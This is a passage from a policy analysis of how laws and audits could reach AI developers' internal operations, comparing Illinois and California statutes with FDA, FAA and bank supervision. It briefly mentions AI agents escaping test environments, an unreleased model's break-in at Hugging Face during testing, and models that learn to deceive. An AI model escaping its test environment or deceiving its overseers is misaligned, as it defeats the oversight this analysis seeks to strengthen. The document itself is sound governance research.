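The Act's audit provision refers to the requirements of "this Section", which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and misleading statements. That is narrower than Skadden's description of the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. Incident reporting has its own section, so an auditor would not necessarily check whether the group told the state within the 72 hours that Illinois allows, though it would check whether the group followed its own procedure for identifying incidents.

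The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, so the audit extends well beyond the product. But the auditor mostly measures the developer against its own promises. Suppose the California subsidiary's framework allows internal use until a model passes 80% of a set of hacking tests. The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests and what the model scored. If it scored 75%, the group complied, even if the auditor thinks 40% would have been a safer limit. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor can therefore make some criticisms of how the company manages safety, but not of where it sets its limits.

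The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not specify who must hand them over. It is most naturally read as requiring the developer to do so, and the auditor could therefore struggle to get the data centre's security records if the Texas subsidiary has them and refuses to share them. Illinois could argue that the four companies together are the developer, because its law has the same broad definition of a "person" as New York's. No court has considered that argument, and the law does not expressly require an affiliate to cooperate.

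Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer redact that version too, so an official may learn that the auditor found a material deviation without learning what it was. However, the law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them.

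### What different levels of access reveal

Each kind of access answers some of an auditor's questions and leaves others open:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | How the group trained the model and who uses it internally |
| Weights, with hardware to run them | What the model can do without its usual safeguards | Who had access to it in June |
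| Training records | Size and dates of the run, and which saved copies staff tested | Whether managers ignored a worrying result |
| Access logs | Who used the model, with which permissions, and what its agents did | Why the company granted those permissions |
| Staff and internal messages | Why managers made a decision, and where practice differs from the written rules | Whether the recollections are accurate |

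The word "materials" in the Illinois law clearly covers training records and access logs, but less clearly covers the weights. The law does not mention interviews. An auditor could argue that they cannot check a written policy without talking to the people who apply it, but a developer that wanted a quick audit could offer documents and little else.

Illinois lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read everything on its premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they slow auditors down, especially with records such as access logs, which may have millions of entries and are useless without software to search them.

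### California's auditors and verifiers

Two California laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither they nor the state's earlier SB 53 requires an audit. One of the two, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 to register with the state's Government Operations Agency (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the example group chose to have someone check its compliance with SB 53, that person would have to register.

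The auditor gives the report to the company and must keep it for ten years, but neither has to send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. If the Texas subsidiary refused to show its records, the auditor would have to note the refusal in the report, but AB 1405 gives no power to overcome it.

Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was significantly responsible at the company for the subject being audited. The final law also bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company while they are taking part in the audit, but they can do so once their part ends. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the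 law's.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that AI auditing had no objective standards and that a register without them would encourage poor audits, according to Citizen Portal. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to certify that a model is safe, but it is less persuasive for much of the auditor's work at the example group, since comparing a list of authorised users with an access log can be done with existing methods.

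The second law, SB 813, comes closer to examining whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The state will designate independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must have its application rules and criteria ready by January 2028. The criteria concern a system or model "in operation", which could include one that only employees use. They also require independence from the assessed company "or its affiliates", so a verifier that depended on the Delaware parent for its operations should not qualify to assess the California subsidiary.

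But no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the law does not make affiliates cooperate with them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". An early version would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm from a certified model, and a later one would have given them a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a case. This avoids protecting a careless developer that found a lenient verifier, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

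### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training as well as deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

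The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If the example group intended to monitor one in every thousand of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that the software did so without asking whether that was enough.

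Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord's published commitments contain no duty to send findings to a regulator or to make affiliates cooperate. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits, but a voluntary promise would not qualify.

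| Measure | What the auditor checks | Who must have an audit | Must an affiliate cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, plus internal controls | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No express duty |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody | No |
| California SB 813 | Risks of a system or model in operation | Nobody | No |
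| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work as it intended | Six signatories, by voluntary promise | No published commitment |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has since gone further than the accord. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six researchers as they would to colleagues.

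METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Some others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle group of evaluators receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees.

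A separate METR project shows why these terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, its estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A regulator relying on system cards would have been unlikely to learn this.

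For this project, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot see it to judge whether they would have interpreted it differently.

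Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weak one for keeping it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. It could fulfil the accord without meeting Altman's promise,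 because the accord asks for an outside evaluator but does not specify how much that person may see.

Neither company had a legal duty to do any of this, and either could presumably end the arrangement when its contracts allow. The evaluators' access at Anthropic also covers only that company. They can ask staff how Anthropic protects weights in a rented data centre, but they are not entitled to inspect the landlord's guards.

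### Audits of large online platforms

The EU already requires audits of services that belong to large corporate groups. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. The company then has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

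Article 37 is clearer about access than the Illinois law. The platform must let the auditor see all relevant data and premises and must answer questions, orally or in writing. The independence rules also cover any company connected with the platform, so an auditor may not sell the platform or a connected company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

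The provider of the service still has the duty to give auditors access. At Meta, an Irish company provides Instagram to Europeans, while many of the engineers who design it work in California. The auditor has a right to the data but may have to get it through a company that did not produce it. The example group's Irish subsidiary would have the same difficulty providing the training log.

### A clause for all four companies

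A scope clause based on what each company does would avoid much of this trouble. In plain words, it could read:

Every year, an independent auditor examines each company in the developer's group that bought, leased or operated compute for a frontier model, trained or tested the model, stored its weights, used it, supplied it to customers, or set budgets or limits for any of this work. The audit covers unreleased models too. Each company must give the auditor access to the records, systems, premises and staff it needs, wherever they are. If a company refuses, the auditor tells the regulator, and the refusal counts as a violation by the developer. The regulator receives the full audit report.

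All four companies in the example group would come under this clause, for different reasons:

| Company | Why the clause applies | What the auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware parent | Sets the budgets | Board papers on security spending and the decision to release |
| California subsidiary | Trains, tests, stores and uses the model | Training log, test results, access log, weights |
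| Texas subsidiary | Leases and operates the data centres | Lease, guards' records, which work ran on which chips |
| Irish subsidiary | Supplies the model | Customers' reports of problems, staff access to internal models |

A state might struggle to enforce an order against the Irish company, so the clause holds the developer responsible if that company refuses. This works only if the penalty is large enough to matter to the parent. The clause covers only companies in the group, so if an unrelated cloud company operated the chips, the developer would need a contract giving the auditor access.

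Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. If 12 specialists spent ten weeks at the California subsidiary at $4,000 a day each, their fees would total $2.4 million. Sending two of them to each of the other three companies for two weeks would add $240,000. Three weeks of tests on 1,000 chips would bring the total to about $3.6 million, less than 1% of the $430 million cost of the training run's chips. The fees are guesses, but even if they were five times higher, most of the expense would come from examining the company that trains the model, so leaving out the other three would save little.

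Confidentiality is a more serious problem, since an auditor who could copy the weights would be one more person a thief could bribe. Auditors rarely need a copy, because they can run their tests on the developer's own hardware. The example group's board papers might also contain acquisition plans unrelated to safety, and the parent should be able to withhold those pages if the auditor can confirm they are irrelevant. The regulator should receive the full report and the public a redacted one. Regulators can leak too, but an audit requirement loses much of its purpose if they can't see the findings.

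Auditor independence is harder to secure while the developer chooses who audits it. Illinois forbids paying for a good result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the next year. The state's ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the auditor, so a firm with a large consulting contract from the Irish subsidiary could argue that it remained eligible. Applying the ban to the whole group would exclude that firm. Letting the regulator choose the auditor, with the developer still paying, would keep the developer from replacing auditors it finds too strict.

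The shortage of qualified people is the best reason to introduce such a clause gradually. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the companies trust few organisations with this work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His company works in the same business, and he offers no measurements. Still, six people is a small number for a developer with well over 100,000 evaluation runs to review.

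A yearly audit needs fewer specialists than a permanent team at every company. If each audit took 12 people ten weeks, auditing all six signatories of the White House accord would take 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time staff. Accountants could examine the leases and budgets, and security auditors could inspect the Texas data centre. The scarce specialists could concentrate on the California subsidiary's tests and training records, where even an experienced accountant might not recognise a bad result.

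## How regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks came to inspect the company

Illinois's yearly audits of AI developers do not start until 2028, so the best evidence on what officials can learn inside a company comes from older industries. Drug and bank regulators gained much of their access after disasters showed that examining only a product, or only one company in a group, was not enough. American aviation officials already had wide access when a panel blew out of a Boeing jet in 2024, but had used it poorly.

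### From the medicine to the factory

The first federal food and drug law, passed in 1906, covered only the product itself. Government chemists examined samples, and the authorities could seize a medicine that was impure or mislabelled. In 1937 a manufacturer sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 107 people died. According to Lehnhard's *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1973), Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

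The 1938 Act also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect factories, but one section allowed an inspection only with the owner's permission, while another required the owner to give it. The Supreme Court found the two sections inconsistent in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), and Congress amended the Act in 1953 so that inspectors needed only to give written notice. Courts later ruled that a business could turn away an inspector who had no search warrant, but they have made exceptions for closely regulated industries.

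Thalidomide, a sedative that can cause severe birth defects, is a closer parallel to the internal use of AI models. The FDA never approved it for sale, so the 1938 rule worked as Congress intended. But doctors had received the drug for experimental use. An FDA survey in 1962 found that they had given it to 3,879 women of childbearing age, nine of whom had a malformed child.

Congress then extended inspections of prescription drug makers to everything bearing on a violation of the Act. It required manufacturers to register every year and the FDA to inspect each plant at least once every two years. The 1962 amendments also made a drug legally "adulterated" if its factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody could find anything wrong with the tablets. This allowed a regulator of products to treat a badly run factory as a defect in the product.

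### What an FDA inspector may read

The current inspection powers are in section 704 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. At a plant that makes drugs or medical devices, inspectors can examine records, processes and controls as well as the goods. They don't have to wait for a sale, because the section covers goods that a company is making or storing "for introduction into interstate commerce". Five kinds of data are off limits, three of them with exceptions:

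| Data | What inspectors may see anyway |
|---|---|
| Financial | Nothing |
| Pricing | Nothing |
| Sales | Shipments |
| Personnel | Qualifications of technical and professional staff |
| Research | Data on new drugs, devices and tobacco products that other rules require the company to report or open to inspection |

Under a list like this, an official visiting the example group could check its security engineers' qualifications but not the Delaware parent's budget for their work. The exception for research data is valuable because a company that wants approval for a new drug has to do much of its research under FDA rules. AI developers need no such approval, so an AI law that copied the exclusion could prevent a regulator from seeing most of what it needs.

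Section 704 also exempts those who make drugs or devices "solely for use in research, teaching, or chemical analysis and not for sale". The exemption refers to the "third sentence" of an earlier paragraph. That was the sentence about drugs until 2022, when Congress inserted one about cosmetics before it and forgot to change the number. Read literally, the exemption no longer covers drug inspections, though Congress presumably didn't intend that. A developer that kept all its models to itself would look much like these exempt researchers, but it may pose more risk to outsiders, since a chemist with a few grams of a new compound rarely endangers anyone outside the building.

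Other amendments have allowed the FDA to demand records without visiting, from drug makers since 2012 and from device makers since 2022. It must describe what it wants and give a reason. Another 2022 amendment confirmed that the FDA can inspect the places where companies test their products, including in trials before approval. It can inspect the company behind a study, its contractors, research ethics boards and anyone else who runs such a study, and it can access the electronic systems that hold the results. Under a similar rule for AI, the Texas subsidiary would have to give inspectors access to its servers if it had run the tests, regardless of who owned it.

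The Act treats drugs and devices as adulterated if they come from a factory that refuses an inspection. The FDA cannot force a foreign factory to admit inspectors, but it can stop the factory's products at the American border.

### The company's own audits

A manufacturer usually knows its weaknesses better than an inspector does, and its internal audits record many of them. For a long time the FDA did not ask device makers for these audit reports. *The QMSR Goes Live*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the agency wanted companies to examine themselves thoroughly, which they might not do if inspectors could use the results to find faults.

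The FDA's previous quality regulation for medical devices exempted internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from inspection. That exemption ended on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), confirms that inspectors may now read all three. They may also review quality records from before the change. The agency argues that this adds no burden because manufacturers already have to give such documents to other regulators.

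The new regulation does not cover drugs. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) points out that an older FDA policy guide, under which inspectors do not review audit reports during routine inspections, was still on the agency's website the day after the change. Drug makers can presumably still rely on the guide, but device makers would be unwise to.

It is too early to know whether device makers will write less candid audits. The FDA's point about other regulators is mildly reassuring, since companies have kept auditing themselves even though they must show those regulators the results. The risk of less candor is probably greater for AI developers. State laws mostly measure them against frameworks they wrote themselves, so a candid internal report might be the only evidence that a framework is too weak, and managers might prefer not to commission it.

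Section 704 also allows private inspections of device makers, on stricter terms than Illinois sets for AI audits. A device maker with a good record may choose and pay an independent inspector accredited by the FDA, but the FDA can reject the choice if it has concerns about the inspector's relationship with the company. The inspector must send the report to the FDA and the company at the same time, within three weeks, and tell the FDA immediately about any unreasonable risk to public health. In Illinois, the developer receives the report first and can redact the state's copy. Employees who lie to an accredited inspector also risk prosecution under the federal law on false statements. The FDA's authority to run the programme expires in October 2027 unless Congress renews it.

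### Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacturer's system for building it. To keep the production approval, a manufacturer must maintain a quality system with 15 elements, including control of documents, tools and suppliers. It must also let the FAA inspect that system at its own factories and those of its suppliers.

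The FAA delegates some of its work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees have carried out inspections and issued airworthiness certificates, which an aircraft needs before it can fly passengers. The agency took back the job of issuing these certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after two 737 MAXs had crashed, and for new 787s in 2022.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX soon after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Factory workers had removed the plug's bolts during repair work and had not put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* that Boeing had not trained, guided and supervised its workers adequately. The board named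 the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

The FAA responded with a special audit of Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and the Wichita, Kansas, factory of Spirit AeroSystems, then a separate company that made fuselages for Boeing. About 35 officials spent six weeks on it, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Boeing had about 48 hours' notice, instead of the usual one to two weeks.

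| Result of the 2024 audit | Boeing | Spirit |
|---|---|---|
| Product audits | 89 | 13 |
| Failed | 33 (37%) | 7 (54%) |
| Alleged violations | 97 | 21 |

Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) gives the numbers of failed audits, citing The New York Times. The numbers of alleged violations come from the Senate memo, and one audit could produce several allegations. Many findings concerned how people worked, which an official could not easily have learned from a finished aircraft. The FAA recorded 23 examples of employees who did not follow a process or lacked the skill for it. It also found weak control over scrap parts, which workers could have installed by mistake.

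Before the accident, the FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times in three years, when its own rules required 54 audits, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). But inspectors largely chose what to examine, often picking areas they already knew, and they seldom came unannounced or outside the weekday day shift. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which happen only on other shifts. If each audit had covered one process, the FAA would have needed nearly 70 years to check them all.

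Inspectors also failed to connect what they found. They classed only three of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 plant as systemic. One violation they classed as isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA did not make Boeing look for the root cause of violations classed as isolated. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it received reports of ten agents escaping through the same flaw in a test environment and treated them as ten separate accidents.

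The agency knew less about suppliers. It had no complete list of them, although the inspector general had pointed this out in 2008. One senior inspector built a spreadsheet of more than 700 primary suppliers, but it left out those companies' own suppliers. The FAA could have asked for the records of first article inspections at any time, but it did not require inspectors to read them. These inspections check whether a new production process can make a correct part. One supplier of 787 fuselage sections did its first such check on the 534th section it made. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had a completed check, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors, though seven sections are too few to prove much.

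After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month (Michigan Public, 2025). Boeing had built as many as 52 a month in 2018. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It also required Boeing to write an improvement plan, and new regulations give the company until May 2027 to introduce a formal system for identifying and managing safety risks.

The FAA says it has "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing, but conditions in the factory changed more slowly. In May 2024, when the production limit was already in force, Boeing surveyed about 2,100 production workers, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

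### BCCI and the supervision of whole banking groups

Banks need a licence to operate, so the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) always had supervisors. It began in 1972 and grew to do business in about 70 countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its senior managers worked mostly from London. Luxembourg's authority had no power to supervise the holding company, which was not a bank. The Luxembourg bank did nearly all its business abroad, including through branches in Britain. The Bank of England supervised those branches but relied on Luxembourg's authority to supervise the bank they belonged to.

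Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors, which made it easier for managers to hide bad loans by moving them from one set of books to the other. They concealed further losses with the help of ICIC, a formally separate Cayman company that BCCI's own people ran.

In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries began meeting to discuss BCCI, but none of them was responsible for the whole group. Price Waterhouse, which by then audited both banks, told the Bank of England about serious irregularities in 1990. The Bank of England commissioned a full investigation in March 1991. The auditors reported massive fraud, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed the group's main operations.

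The remedy was consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines the combined accounts and risks of a whole banking group. If a manager moves a bad loan from Luxembourg to the Cayman Islands, it stays in the total. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, had recommended cooperation between supervisors since 1975. A year after BCCI closed, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules:

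- a capable authority in the home country supervises the whole group
- the home and host authorities both agree before a bank opens a branch or subsidiary abroad
- the home authority can collect information from the group's foreign offices
- a host country that considers these standards unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out

The standards were not law, and the Committee could only invite other countries to endorse them, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. The fourth rule gave banks and their home countries a reason to comply anyway. US and EU legislation went further. From December 1991, a foreign bank needed approval to open an office in the United States from the Federal Reserve, which considered whether the bank's home authority supervised it on a consolidated basis. In 1995 the EU required a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered office,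 and required authorities to refuse a licence if the bank's links with other companies prevented effective supervision. BCCI would have had trouble meeting either EU condition.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the new rules did not significantly improve regulation and that banks could still get around them. Secrecy laws in some countries could prevent a home supervisor from seeing customers' records. An owner could also hold two banks directly, leaving no parent bank for a home supervisor to examine. Supervisors encountered enough problems that the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) added 29 recommendations.

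The example group has a similar structure, with a holding company that sells nothing and subsidiaries that answer to different authorities. Most groups organised this way are honest. The group's European customers deal with an Irish company, but the AI Office, unlike a host-country bank supervisor, cannot make the group's access to the market depend on whether an American authority supervises the whole group.

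### AIG's supervisor

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) had a supervisor with authority over the whole group. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower or a bundle of loans defaults. By the end of 2007 the subsidiary had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt, including about $78 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by American mortgages. Its managers thought losses extremely unlikely. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the debt lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, even if nobody had defaulted.

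State regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies but had no authority over its Financial Products subsidiary. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision had that authority because AIG owned a small savings bank, which made the Office the supervisor of the holding company and gave it access to the other subsidiaries. The Office presented itself to European regulators as AIG's consolidated supervisor.

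Staff at the Office of Thrift Supervision examined AIG Financial Products and criticised some of its controls, but they missed the danger of demands for cash on its swaps. They saw their main task as protecting AIG's savings bank, which held well under 1% of the group's assets. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, the Office's former director said that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was. That month AIG could not meet the demands, and the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion. Congress abolished the Office two years later and transferred its supervision of holding companies to the Federal Reserve.

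A product regulator with new powers over an AI developer's whole group could repeat this mistake. If officials thought their job was to protect a chatbot's users, they might read a log of agents doing AI research and find nothing that concerned them. Officials can use the EU's test of an undertaking to identify the companies in a group, but not to work out which risks to look for.

### What carries over to AI developers

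Much of these regulators' influence comes from things a company needs from them:

| Authority | What the company needs first | What officials compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Approval of a new drug or high-risk device | Manufacturing rules and the terms of approval |
| FAA | Approval of design and production, and a certificate for each aircraft | The approved design and quality system |
| Bank supervisor | A licence | Capital, loans and other accounts |
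| AI Office | No approval | The AI Act and the developer's own framework |
| California, New York and Illinois | No approval | State law and the developer's own framework |

A new drug stays off the market while the FDA has unanswered questions about it, so the company has good reason to answer quickly. An AI model usually stays on sale while the AI Office waits for a reply. The FAA could limit Boeing's output because Boeing needed the agency's production approval and its certificates for new aircraft. An AI developer needs nobody's approval to double the number of agents working inside the company, and only proposals to license developers would change that.

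Regulators can inspect a company without first having to approve its products. Most foods need no approval before sale, but FDA inspectors have long been able to enter the factories that make them. Legislators could therefore let officials enter an AI developer's premises without requiring the developer to hold a licence. The main drawback is that the regulator would have to rely on fines or a recall if it found something wrong.

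The lack of an agreed measure of safety is harder to solve. An inspector at Boeing can compare an aircraft with its drawings and see that a bolt is missing. A bank supervisor can calculate a capital ratio. Under the 1988 Basel rules, a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets had to have at least $8 billion in capital. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is training compute, but no level of compute makes a model acceptable. Financial measures can miss problems too, as they did at AIG, whose accounts showed little sign of trouble until late.

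Inspectors could therefore be most effective on questions with clear answers in a developer's records, such as whether a person who left in May still had access to the weights in June, or whether the monitoring software was running when an agent misbehaved. They would need specialists and probably some tolerance for disagreement to judge whether a model was too dangerous to use.

First article inspections offer a better way to deal with models that change between assessments than the state laws do. Under Boeing's industry standards, a manufacturer must repeat the inspection after certain changes, such as a new design, a move to another factory or a different company making the part, whether or not it considers the change important. A comparable list for the example group might include new tools, further training on the company's own code, and moving the model to another subsidiary. The 787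 case shows that somebody also has to check that the inspections took place.

If all 35 officials worked full time on the special audit of Boeing and Spirit, it took about 210 person-weeks for two factories, considerably more than the 120 person-weeks assumed earlier for an audit of the California subsidiary. The FAA could find that many people at short notice because it already employed them, and an AI regulator would likewise have to hire its inspectors before an accident happened.

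## Ways to extend oversight to central functions

Even with enough skilled inspectors, an AI regulator could examine only what its statute allowed. Legislators who want it to reach compute purchasing, training and internal use have at least five ways to write that statute. Most American proposals of 2026 combine several.

| Design | What the statute would provide | First claim on the example group |
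|---|---|---|
| Wider product inspection | Once a model is on sale, officials may examine anything that affects its safety | October |
| Rules for large developers | Duties depend on a company's size or its spending on AI | January or earlier |
| Separate reports | The developer reports compute purchases, training runs and internal use as they happen | January |
| One supervisor for the group | One authority oversees every company in the group, and the parent has duties of its own | January or earlier |
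| Prior approval | The developer needs permission to train, use or release a model | Before March, June or October, depending on the step |

### Wider product inspection

The smallest change would keep release as the trigger for oversight but let officials examine the records, systems, premises and staff of any company whose work affects the safety of a product on the market. The authority that already supervises the product would carry out these examinations. Drug regulators apply a similar principle when they treat a medicine as defective because the factory that made it is badly run.

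From October, officials could trace a fault in the example group's chatbot back to the California subsidiary's training log or the Texas subsidiary's security records. They could reach all three central functions, but only after a fault occurs and only as far as each function affects the chatbot. The group's lawyers would probably argue, perhaps successfully, that the number of agents doing AI research has nothing to do with the chatbot's customers.

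The design does not cover a model that the developer never sells. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has this gap even though it is meant for emergency shutdown. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

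### Rules for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Like Caputo, they object that compute thresholds miss gains from longer reasoning. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released in September 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

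Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the counting rules will become harder to write. For example, states would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a successor model that trains with far less compute because a covered model discovered its design. States could give different answers, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

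A law could instead apply to developers whose models have dangerous capabilities, but that would discourage developers from testing for those capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Many of these capabilities are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Other risks do not belong to any single model. A company may fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety procedure. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, can work together on a task. An agent with no knowledge of biological weapons may be able to get it from a weaker model.

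Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules on how AI is used as the main approach. A customer cannot correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Such rules can also burden far more businesses. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill could have required an employer to write a risk assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

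They prefer the comparison with banks. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product because it needs constant monitoring and one compromised model can affect others that it helps to build or supervise.

Their sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is only an example. Legislators could count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test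 with a training threshold.

At $2 per chip-hour, the example group's training run costs about $430 million, and running the same 100,000 chips internally from June to the end of September costs another $590 million. If the chips do only AI research in those four months, the total is $1.02 billion and the planning clause covers the group from January. If half the chips do other work, the total falls to about $720 million, and whether the clause covers the group depends on salaries and other research costs.

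Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties a company-based rule would impose, which could range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants, with site licences and continuous inspection. They do show how such a rule could simplify disclosure, because nobody would have to decide when a model that changes every day becomes a new one. The developer would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

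Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the omission of smaller developers a more worrying objection than evasion. If models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, rules for the largest companies would not be enough. They reply that the most advanced developers would still create risks of their own and need special rules. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A trigger that used either spending or training compute would cover some smaller developers, but it would bring back the counting problems.

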